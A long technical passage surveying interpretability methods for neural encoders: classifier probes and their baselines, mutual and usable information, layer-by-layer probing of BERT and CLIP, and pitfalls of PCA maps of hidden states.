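Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained a probe to predict a nearby word from a single BERT state, using a vocabulary of 8,282 words. The probe was nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 64 units. At the best layer for each position, its accuracy was 62.3% for the next word, 51.2% for the previous word, 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. Accuracy was only 6% to 12% when the probe used the vectors that enter BERT's first layer, before any attention.

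This result led to the context-only hypothesis, which says that a probe might use only the identities of neighbouring words. For example, a probe for nudity applied at the word "woman" could recognise "naked" as the previous word and apply a rule about that word, even if the encoder had never combined the two into a description of a person. In CLIP, the causal mask limits this shortcut to earlier words.

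Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that before a study claims to have found linguistic structure, it should reject the hypothesis that the probe is just using information about neighbouring words. They also argue that none of the usual comparisons can do this. If a probe does better on BERT's states than on plain word vectors, for example, the neighbouring words may account for the difference. Making the probe weaker did not help either. They trained probes to name the grammatical relation between two words, using either BERT's middle layer or its input vectors. If the middle layer encoded such relations more directly, its advantage should have been largest when the probe had little training data. But the input vectors gave higher accuracy with up to 1,024 examples, and the middle layer did better only with more.

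Kunz and Kuhlmann did not show that probes for grammar actually rely on neighbouring words. But because probes may do so, being able to read information at one place in the encoder is not enough to show that it is computed there.

A probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property, such as neighbouring words. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) tested 1,620 candidate cases in language models doing arithmetic and found 89% of them decodable. But the directions for most pairs of concepts overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because the concepts depended on the same digits. The paper concludes that accuracy alone is not evidence of structure specific to one concept.

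### Encoders that have learned nothing

Probes can do well even on a network with random weights, so high accuracy alone doesn't show what training taught the encoder. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through untrained layers reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains that any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, allows a linear readout. In its tests, six pretrained vision transformers had more structure than random features would give, but far less than if the probed properties had dominated the representation.

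Results were similar for language. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained network on ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on its output, compared with 96.6% on the trained network's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained one.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, blame such near-ties mainly on the test data. They examined 17 common datasets for probing grammar and meaning, and found that many test items also appear in the training data, always with the same label. A probe can answer these from memory. They removed such items and compared BERT with a copy with random weights. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the remaining items.

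| Task | Items solvable from memory | Trained BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1% | 83.3% | 24.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on (OntoNotes) | 70.5% | 88.0% | 35.8% |
| Type of phrase (OntoNotes) | 45.0% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| Whether two words have a direct grammatical link (Penn Treebank) | 68.0% | 64.5% | 63.1% |
| What a difficult pronoun refers to | 29.0% | 48.4% | 49.7% |

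On most tasks, then, a probe can use something in trained encoders that random ones lack. The reason for the earlier ties is less certain. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's figures imply that, before any filtering, random BERT scored about 66% on parts of speech, against 97% for trained BERT. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network may have done much better than this random BERT because it started from ELMo's word vectors, whereas the random BERT had no trained parts. The filtered results also do not refute the context-only hypothesis, since trained BERT could be ahead simply by recording the neighbouring words more clearly.

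An encoder with random weights is still a useful comparison and takes little compute. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which probes language models for the geometry of technical drawings, combines it with shuffled labels and a probe on the raw input. If the probe on the raw input is as accurate as the probe on the model's layers, those layers may have added nothing.

### When accuracy is low

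The linear probe's score on grammatical links understates what BERT's states contain, although the last two rows of the table look like evidence that BERT represents neither these links nor difficult pronouns. On the same filtered test for grammatical links, a probe with a hidden layer scored 86.7%, 22 points above the linear probe. It also scored 80.1% on random BERT, so much of the improvement came from the probe itself, and the higher score is not a reliable measure of what BERT's states contain either.

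A linear probe can miss a property that the states determine exactly. Suppose the states for four groups of texts lie at the corners of a square, and the property holds at two opposite corners. No straight line separates these from the other two, so a linear probe can classify at most three corners correctly. In the modular division experiment, a linear probe could decode the circular arrangement but could recover almost nothing from the model's other solutions, even though the MLP could use them just as well.

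*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a milder example from natural language, 2021 work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. The survey distinguishes whether information is present from whether it can be decoded linearly.

### States that contain the whole text

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if presence is the question, probing is nearly pointless. They measure presence by mutual information:

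I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the property, such as a word's part of speech, and R is the hidden state. H(T) is the average uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a minimum for the information the state contains about T. On this view, researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, and there is no distinction between a probe that finds the property and one that learns the task.

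The data-processing inequality says that calculation cannot add information. BERT's states are a calculation on the sentence S, so they cannot tell us more about T than S does. If every sentence also produces different states, one could in principle calculate S back from them, so they cannot tell us less:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

BERT's states must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence it received. An untrained BERT's states would contain the same amount, provided they were also unique to each sentence. A perfect probe would therefore measure facts about language and nothing about the encoder.

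Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes are not perfect. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, across eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate in only five languages, and in Tamil its estimate was lower by 3.5% of the total uncertainty. In theory BERT's estimate cannot be lower, because its states also determine the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimate to limited training data. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in all eleven languages, by at most 12%.

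The argument depends on every state being unique. Pimentel and colleagues assume this for BERT, reasoning that two vectors of real numbers are very unlikely to be exactly equal. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of it for causal language models. With probability one, any two different prompts give different states at the last token, after random initialisation and after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

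Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' last states as a function of the model's weights. Every part of the network is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different last states. Randomly initialised weights therefore almost surely fall outside the measure-zero set, and the proof shows that gradient descent almost surely never moves them into it. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) analyses the same property separately for every layer.

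Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then recovered 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's states by going from left to right and trying words at each position until the state matched. This method needs the states at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough in principle, but they leave finding an efficient way to use it to future work.

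The theorem does not cover BERT or T5, where information moves in both directions. CLIP's text encoder has the same causal design as the models in the proof, so its EOS state probably identifies the whole prompt too. Its earlier states cannot, because they don't depend on later words. The state at "naked" is the same whether "woman" or "flame" follows, so Pimentel and colleagues' assumption fails at that position.

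In a causal encoder, mutual information can locate the point where a word enters the text. States before "naked" can contain nothing about that word beyond what the earlier words suggest, while every state from "naked" onwards may contain all of it. The mask sets this boundary, so it would be the same in an untrained network. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on a last-token state, missing information is not the reason. By the same reasoning, a probe's success adds no evidence that the information is present. If every later state contains the whole text so far, all of them contain the word, and only how easily it can be read can differ between them.

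### Information for a particular reader

Alain and Bengio used a photograph of a lion to illustrate the difference between containing information and presenting it in a usable form. A printout of the file's raw bytes contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person would recognize the danger only from the picture.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a definition. They first fix a family V of allowed readers, meaning the prediction methods that someone could use, and then measure how much the best of them gains from seeing the state:

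V-information = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any function in V can reach with the state, and H_V(T) is the lowest without it. If V includes every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, V-information is how much lower the best linear probe's loss is than the loss of a guess based on how common each label is.

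Suppose half the prompts involve nudity, so guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per prompt. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.3 bits at "woman" and 0.9 bits at "sea", the linear information is 0.7 bits at "woman" and 0.1 bits at "sea". Even so, the state at each word could completely determine whether the prompt involves nudity.

V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues' main example is an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption adds a great deal of usable information without adding mutual information. An encoder layer can do something similar by rearranging what earlier layers supplied into a form that a linear probe can read. On this definition, it makes sense to ask where in the encoder a property becomes available to a given class of probes.

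Pimentel and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that future work on probing should focus on ease of extraction. They know of no attempt to define it, except possibly Xu and colleagues' paper.

Description length is another measure of ease. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) calculate how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The total covers both the probe's errors and the effort of specifying or learning the probe, so needing a complicated rule increases the total. Voita and Titov report that this measure does not need the careful tuning that selectivity requires. It also separated ELMo from a random encoder on tasks where the two had nearly the same accuracy.

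Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that measuring description length is necessary for large datasets. By a standard approximation, describing a probe with p parameters, trained on n examples, takes (p/2) × log₂ n bits. For a linear probe on 768-number states, that is about 5,100 bits with 10,000 examples, or half a bit per label, and 0.06 bits per label with 100,000. This number is the same for two encoders with states of the same size, so in their view the encoders differ only in how well the probe fits, which ordinary training already measures. They do not extend this criticism to small datasets, where the bits needed to describe the probe matter most.

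Neither measure determines which family of probes to use. If a safety filter is a linear classifier on CLIP's EOS state, linear probes are the right family because they include the filter. An image generator's attention first weights the states by comparing each with a query, then combines them through a matrix, so a linear probe on one state only approximates what the generator can use.

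## Probing layer by layer

To find where in an encoder a property appears, researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer's hidden states and plot accuracy against depth. For the base version of CLIP, this gives 13 points, one for each of the 12 layers and one for layer 0, meaning the token and position vectors that enter the first layer. The texts and labels stay the same, so differences between the points should come from the states. Researchers then take either the highest point or the first clear rise as the property's location.

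### The order of grammar in BERT

The best-known result of this kind compares BERT with older language software, which often worked as a pipeline. It labelled parts of speech, then grouped words into phrases and linked them grammatically, then identified who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, concluded that BERT represents these steps in the same order.

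They tested the 24-layer version of BERT on eight tasks and summarised each task with two statistics. For the first, the probe receives a mixture of all the layers:

probe input at a token = γ × (s₀ × state at layer 0 + s₁ × state at layer 1 + … + s₂₄ × state at layer 24)

The weights s₀ to s₂₄ are positive, add up to 1 and are the same for every text. Training sets them together with the probe and the scale γ. The "centre of gravity" is the average layer number under these weights:

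centre of gravity = sum, over all layers ℓ, of ℓ × s_ℓ

The second statistic comes from a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The gain at layer ℓ is the score with layers up to ℓ minus the score with layers up to ℓ − 1, and the "expected layer" is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = (sum of ℓ × gain at ℓ) / (sum of gains)

An advantage of gains over a plain accuracy curve is that a layer should show no gain if it only preserves information from earlier layers, which the probe already has.

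However, an average can fall on a layer that doesn't improve the probe's score. Suppose a probe scores 60% with layer 0 alone. Adding layer 1 raises the score to 80%, adding layer 10 raises it to 90%, and no other layer changes it. The expected layer, which is the average layer weighted by gain in score, is (1 × 20 + 10 × 10) / 30 = 4, even though adding layer 4 gained nothing.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order of tasks in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, but its closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging made the order look less neat. The most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model.

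### The re-examination

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, checked how well the two statistics matched the proposed order. The expected layer matched it closely, with a correlation of 0.93, but the centre of gravity had a correlation of only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks.

They found another explanation for the expected layers. The gains for tasks late in the pipeline were spread more evenly over BERT's layers, and this evenness followed the pipeline order almost as closely as the expected layer did (a correlation of 0.87, ignoring the sign). If gains are spread perfectly evenly over 24 layers, the expected layer is 12.5, so a task with no particular location looks "later" than one whose gains are concentrated near the start. The largest gain came at the first layer for six of the eight tasks and within the first four layers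 for the other two. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data are equally consistent with BERT handling all levels of language in parallel throughout its layers, with information about meaning spread more evenly.

Adding a layer sometimes lowered the probe's score, even though the new probe had access to everything the previous one had. Tenney and colleagues attributed these drops to distracting features that made the probe overfit. If so, the gains from adding layers partly measure how well the probe trained.

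Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) used the more usual method of one probe per layer and concluded that BERT holds surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Niu and colleagues later reanalysed the study's ten tasks. Probes for sentence length and particular words did best at layers 3 and 4, clearly lower than the best layers for the other tasks. But all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked between layers 6 and 9. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and its place in the supposed order was 0.60 for all ten tasks but only 0.27 without the two surface tasks. For verb tense, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differed by just 0.3 percentage points, so a little noise could move the "best" layer a long way.

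Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc, which sets the weight of each token and each layer separately for every sentence. They trained it 20 times per task on BERT-base with different random seeds. The layer with the most weight varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task, and it also varied with the seed. The token with the most weight varied much less. The probe gave most weight to the verb or its ending when predicting tense, and to the subject noun when predicting whether the subject was singular or plural.

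The exception was a task about the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, where GridLoc drew on different kinds of words at different layers. On average, prepositions got the most weight at layer 3.2 and nouns at layer 7.3. So even the information for one task may not be in a single layer.

GridLoc also has weaknesses as evidence. Its recurrent network can carry information from one token to another. Its weights show which states were useful to that probe, but BERT's later layers may rely on different states.

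### Why a property stays readable

The shape of a layer curve depends heavily on the residual stream. Suppose the third layer of CLIP adds a vector at "woman" that marks nudity. Unless a later layer cancels the mark, the curve rises at layer 3 and stays high through the last layer. It would look the same whether layer 4 used the mark, layer 11 used it, or no layer did, so the rise shows only where nudity first becomes readable.

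Accuracy can also rise because a layer reduces unrelated variation, without adding anything about the property. Suppose that, along the probe's direction, prompts with nudity average +1 and other prompts average −1. Within each group, prompts vary because of the other things they describe, and this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at zero then classifies 84% of prompts correctly. If a later layer halves the standard deviation and leaves the averages unchanged, the same probe classifies 98% correctly.

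Accuracy may also fall because later layers add scatter, even though the original mark is still there. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has erased anything.

Linear probes on 25 models, from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, can identify a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, throughout the layers, mostly with 90% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy for the word's dictionary form starts high and falls in deeper layers. This pattern appears in the encoders BERT and DeBERTa as well as in the language models that make up most of the group.

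BERT represents about 93% of English words in the test data as a single token, so the tense of a form such as "walked" may already be readable at layer 0. That would explain the flat curve for inflection. On control tasks, the inflection probes had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 in most of the six languages tested, but the dictionary-form probes had almost none. The dictionary-form probes were essentially memorising words, so their falling curve mainly shows how easily word identity can be recovered at each depth.

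### What to compare a layer with

Layer 0 is the first baseline to check, because later layers did not compute what a probe can already decode there. In Tenney and colleagues' tests, a probe on layer 0 correctly labeled the part of speech of 89% of words. BERT's 24 layers could therefore add at most 11 percentage points of accuracy.

For a state that represents the whole text, the usual layer-0 baseline is misleadingly weak. At layer 0, CLIP's EOS state differs between prompts only in its position vector, so a probe can learn only the prompt's length from it. A nudity probe's accuracy would therefore start near chance and rise as soon as attention copied information about the word "naked" into the EOS state. A fairer baseline would train a probe on the average of all the input vectors in the prompt. If that probe detects nudity about as well as a probe on the final EOS state, the encoder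 has gathered information about the words into one state but may have added little beyond which words the prompt contains.

Probing an untrained copy of the encoder helps show whether a gain between layers comes from training. Attention with random weights also copies information between tokens, so a probe at "woman" might detect "naked" after one layer even in an untrained network. Some of BERT's large first-layer gains could arise this way. If the untrained copy's curve rises at the same layer and by the same amount, the rise comes from the architecture and the input vectors.

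The third comparison is with the previous layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, criticise the habit of reporting the layer with the highest score. They propose measuring each layer's gain over the previous one, along with its contribution to the model's overall performance. Measuring the gain narrows the question to one layer's attention heads and MLP block. However, it does not show whether the layer added information or reduced scatter, and the gain is a small difference between two noisy scores. In the tense example, where layers 6 and 11 were within 0.3 points of each other, gains measured from a single training run would mean very little.

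### Curves for whole sentences

Most of these studies probe individual words or short phrases. Nikolaev and Padó instead examined pooled embeddings in four families of encoders, averaging all the token states at each layer. They used pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and trained a matrix M so that the distance between two projected vectors matched the difference in meaning:

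loss for one pair = (length of M × (vector 1 − vector 2) − rated difference in meaning)²

The probe can use at most as many dimensions as M has rows. The table gives the rank correlation between the probe's distances and the human ratings on test pairs, averaged over ten runs.

| Encoder and probe size | Layer 2 | Layer 8 | Layer 14 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 64 dimensions | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
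| BERT-large, 1,024 dimensions | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa-large, 64 dimensions | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| ELECTRA-large, 128 dimensions | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| T5-large encoder, 128 dimensions | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

With 64 dimensions, BERT scores best at the final layer, but the second layer is only 0.04 behind. With 1,024 dimensions, scores from the same states fall towards layer 20 and then recover. A reader would draw different conclusions about where BERT represents sentence meaning depending on which result they saw.

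The encoders also differ from one another. ELECTRA has the same general design as BERT but a different training task, and its scores peak about a third of the way up and then decline. The scores for T5's encoder fall through most of its layers and then jump at the last one. Normalisation may explain this jump, rather than sentence meaning being computed at the last layer. T5 normalises the running sum itself only after the last layer, so the probe at layer 24 receives vectors on a different scale. The last-layer score also rises sharply, from 0.45 to 0.74, when the probe's size increases from 64 to 128 dimensions. Nikolaev and Padó did not test how much of the jump comes from normalisation.

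Probe accuracy also depends on the task. In one test, the probe had to place a sentence closer to one that followed from it than to one that contradicted it. On one common dataset, it was about 93% accurate in the lower layers of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. On a dataset designed to be hard, it rarely did much better than chance at any layer.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers more broadly, using each one's output as the embedding for 32 tasks of classification, clustering and reranking search results. Some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task. The average advantage was between 2 and 16 percentage points depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. BERT was the only model built as an encoder. The others included the text-generating transformers Pythia and Llama 3, the state-space model Mamba, and language models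 converted to use attention in both directions.

Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the training task, which for BERT is predicting hidden words. This is consistent with a property remaining in the residual stream but becoming harder to use. Tasks that compare embeddings directly have no trained probe to pick out the useful directions, so anything the last layers add for predicting words affects the measured similarity of two texts.

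Training a model to produce embeddings seems to move the best layer later. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that embedding models usually scored highest in their last few layers, though not always the final one. Word-level features were hardest to recover in the middle layers, but scores on tasks about meaning stayed flat or rose only slowly there, so the loss of word-level information did not by itself make meaning easier to recover. There is some reason to expect a late peak in CLIP, because its training also acts on its final EOS state, but none of these comparisons included CLIP.

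### A baseline without hidden states

Sometimes a simple rule that ignores the model's internals locates something as well as a probe does. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this on two sizes of Qwen3, a text-generating language model. They were looking for the step in the model's written reasoning at which a solution to a mathematics problem becomes almost impossible to rescue.

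To find the failing step in each wrong solution, the researchers had the model continue several times from many points in the solution. They labelled the first step from which the success rate stayed at or below 10% as the failing step. These steps tend to come late, with a median position 70% of the way through the solution for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The baseline therefore always guessed the same fraction of the solution's length.

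A probe trained to find the failing step did not beat this rule in any of 10 runs on 2,289 wrong solutions by the smaller model. A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps of the failing step. For the larger model, the researchers tried one other kind of probe, which scored below the rule with all five random seeds. These probes were small transformers, which are far more flexible than linear probes, so nonlinear storage of the information does not by itself explain their failure.

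The hidden states were slightly more useful for predicting whether the final answer would be right. The probe scored 0.81 for both models, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as the number and length of its sentences, scored 0.78 and 0.77. Both leads were smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand to require as evidence that a probe was using information in the states.

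The states may still encode which step failed. Averaging five probes beat the length rule in one of two training set-ups, and labels based on a handful of continuations are noisy. For about half of the solutions, the state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. The choice of layers could matter too. Subhnil and colleagues probed layers 23 and 24 because a layer-by-layer comparison had shown that probes predicted the correctness of the final answer best there, but other layers might better show where a solution went wrong.

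## What principal component analysis shows about hidden states

PCA usually produces a map with one dot per text, while a probe produces a number. Researchers have used PCA on neural networks for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions work from 1991 in which Elman followed the hidden state of a small recurrent network through a sentence, word by word. More recent maps show single attention heads or CLIP's vectors for whole prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts separate in some of the CLIP maps but not in others.

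### From hidden states to a map

The direction of greatest variance is the first principal component, and the second captures the most remaining variance at right angles to it, as Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, explain. For n hidden states h₁ to hₙ, the calculation has four steps:

1. Centre the states by subtracting their average: xᵢ = hᵢ − average state.
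2. Form the covariance matrix: C = (1/n) × (sum, over all texts, of xᵢxᵢᵀ).
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv, and rank them by λ.
4. Project each state onto the top two. The text's position on the map is (v₁ · xᵢ, v₂ · xᵢ).

For CLIP's base version, C is a 512 by 512 matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number in the state, and the other entries measure how pairs of numbers vary together. The variance along any direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv, which is largest when v is the top eigenvector. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector, so dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of variance its component explains.

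Because none of these steps uses the labels, nothing makes the map favour a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts.

Suppose the hidden states vary along only two axes. One reflects prompt length and has a variance of 100, with the same distribution for harmful and harmless prompts. The other reflects harm. Harmful prompts average +1 on it and harmless ones −1, with a variance of 0.25 within each class. If the classes are equally common, the distance between their means adds 1 to the variance on the harm axis, for a total of 1.25. The length axis is therefore the first component, with 100/101.25 = 98.8% of the variance, and it classifies prompts no better than chance. The harm axis has 1.2% of the variance. Each class mean is two standard deviations from zero, so if the values within each class are normally distributed, a threshold at zero classifies 97.7% of prompts correctly.

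A map of both components would still show the two classes, at least if the researcher stretched the vertical axis. But if the states had one more irrelevant axis, with a variance of 50, harm would become the third component. A map of the first two components would then show the classes completely mixed, although a linear probe on the full states would still be 97.7% accurate. Overlap on a PCA map is therefore not evidence of overlap in the full space.

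Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, found much the same in Gemma 3 4B, a text-generating model. The study used 85 short statements, including paradoxes, contradictions and coherent controls. At layer 12, the first component accounted for 92.2% of the variance, and its correlation with the size of the state vector was 0.99995. When Lee scaled all the vectors to the same size, the component's share fell to 26.1%. Maps at four depths showed no clean clusters by statement type. Yet a linear probe distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy (chance is 0.5) of 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18. All the coherent statements were controls, so the probe may have picked up some other difference in how Lee wrote them, though classifiers based on the words alone did no better than 0.52.

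### When the map separates something else

Now suppose the harmful prompts in the collection happen to be longer, so that the class means on the length axis are +15 and −15, with the same variance of 100 within each class. The first component then classifies 93% of prompts correctly. The map shows two groups that match the labels, but the groups would merge if the researcher compared prompts of equal length.

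Style and word choice can have the same effect. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found that the top two components of word states in BERT and XLNet strongly reflect how common a word is. If harmful prompts use rarer words, a map could separate them from harmless ones for that reason alone.

The source of the texts is a particular problem because researchers often take harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. They used the final state of BERT's classification token, without further training. In a plot made with UMAP, a nonlinear alternative to PCA, the four sources formed distinct clusters, and a linear classifier could also separate most of them.

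Bolukbasi and colleagues focused mainly on a different mistake, naming a direction after the texts that score highest on it. For number 221 of the 768 in BERT's state, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one Wikipedia collection began with dates and described historical events. The top sentences from the novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a convincing but wrong account of what the number represents.

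Random directions looked as meaningful as single numbers in the hidden state. Two annotators saw the ten top sentences for a direction without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single numbers, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result for random directions partly to clusters of similar sentences. The most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be close neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it.

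Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily along each of the 768 numbers. It did for 23% to 30% of word-number pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still far more than expected by chance. The team did not test principal components, but a component is also a direction, and researchers often name it by looking at the texts at its two ends. The team recommends repeating the analysis on texts from other sources.

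### Using the labels to choose a direction

A researcher who has labels can use them to choose the direction, not only to colour the points in a PCA plot. The simplest way is to subtract the average harmless state from the average harmful state. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also accounts for how much the states vary within each class.

Let d be the difference between the class means. Let S be the within-class scatter, calculated like the covariance matrix except that each state is centred on the mean of its own class. Along a direction w, the distance between the class means is w · d and the variance within classes is wᵀSw. LDA chooses the direction that makes the distance largest relative to the variance:

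J(w) = (w · d)² / (wᵀSw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Sw = [(wᵀSw) / (w · d)] × d. The part in square brackets is a single number, which changes the length of w but not its direction. The solution is therefore:

w ∝ S⁻¹d

The inverse of S reduces the weight of noisy directions. In the original example, the class means differ only on the harm axis, so LDA and the difference of means give the same direction. The two methods give different directions if harmful prompts are also slightly longer, with means of +1 and −1 on the length axis as well. The within-class variances are still 100 and 0.25.

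| Direction | Weight on length : weight on harm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 100 : 1 | 54% |
| Difference of means | 1 : 1 | 58% |
| LDA | 1 : 400 | 97.7% |

The difference of means gives both axes equal weight, so the large variation in length obscures the signal about harm. The difference of means matches the LDA direction only when S⁻¹d points the same way as d, for example when the states vary equally in all directions.

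LDA is harder to use than the difference of means, which needs only two averages, because the researcher must also estimate S. For 512-number states, S has 131,328 separate entries, and with two classes and fewer than 514 prompts it has no inverse, so the researcher has to add a correction. LDA can also separate arbitrary labels in a small collection, just as a probe can fit labels assigned by coin toss, so a plot along the LDA direction is informative only for prompts that were not used to choose that direction.

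### What varies most in real hidden states

Much of the variation in hidden states has little to do with meaning. An early sign was anisotropy, a tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured it as the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. The average was above zero in almost every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, and usually higher in the upper layers. In GPT-2's last layer, it was almost 1.

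Anisotropy alone does not distort a PCA map. If every hidden state contains the same large vector, all the cosine similarities are high, but PCA removes that vector when it centres the data, so the components reflect only differences between states.

The same few dimensions often have both a large average and a large variance. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call them rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.77. When the researchers removed one of the 768 dimensions in BERT's eleventh layer, the recalculated similarities between words explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones.

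These dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In a PCA plot that mixes states from many positions, the first component may therefore separate punctuation from words. A model may also rely little on a dimension with large variance. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the rogue dimensions in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero, the models' predictions barely changed. The mismatch between a dimension's variance and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

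Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, describe an even more extreme case in models that generate text. A handful of values can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two fixed dimensions, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. They stay nearly constant whatever the input text. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), they also stay roughly constant through most of the middle layers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them to a single number in the input to one MLP block, which triggers them when it passes a threshold.

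A constant value can still dominate PCA if only some of the states have it. Suppose one state in 20 has a value of 1,000 in one dimension, the others have zero in that dimension, and the remaining 511 dimensions each have a variance of 1. The dimension with the massive value has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 1,000² = 47,500, which is 98.9% of the total. The first component would only distinguish tokens that have the massive value from those that don't. If the researcher used only one position per text, and the value were the same in every text, centring would remove it.

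### Standardising and removing components

One remedy is to standardise the states by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every dimension then has a variance of 1, so none can dominate by size alone, but irrelevant variation can still dominate if many dimensions share it. If 100 of CLIP's 512 dimensions rose and fell together with prompt length, one direction would still hold 100/512, or about 20%, of the variance. In the example with two axes, standardising would give length and harm equal variance, which leaves PCA with no basis for ranking them.

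Standardising the hidden states changes the PCA map but not what is linearly decodable. A probe can undo the rescaling by adjusting its weights, unless a penalty on large weights prevents this, and LDA classifies texts exactly as before. Two classes can therefore overlap on one map and separate on the other, even though a linear classifier does equally well on both sets of states.

Removing the top components is riskier because it deletes information. It would help in the example where length is the first component, but in a collection where the texts varied most in how harmful they were, it would delete the information about harm.

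Timkey and van Schijndel compared these remedies by how well similarities between word vectors matched human ratings. They made each word's vector by averaging its states over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising worked best and improved almost every layer, apart from early layers of BERT. Removing the top seven components generally helped, but the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched the ratings poorly. Subtracting the mean was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also varied widely.

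After standardisation, the last layers matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers. Some of the apparent loss of meaning in late layers may therefore come from a few large dimensions, at least in studies that compare vectors directly.

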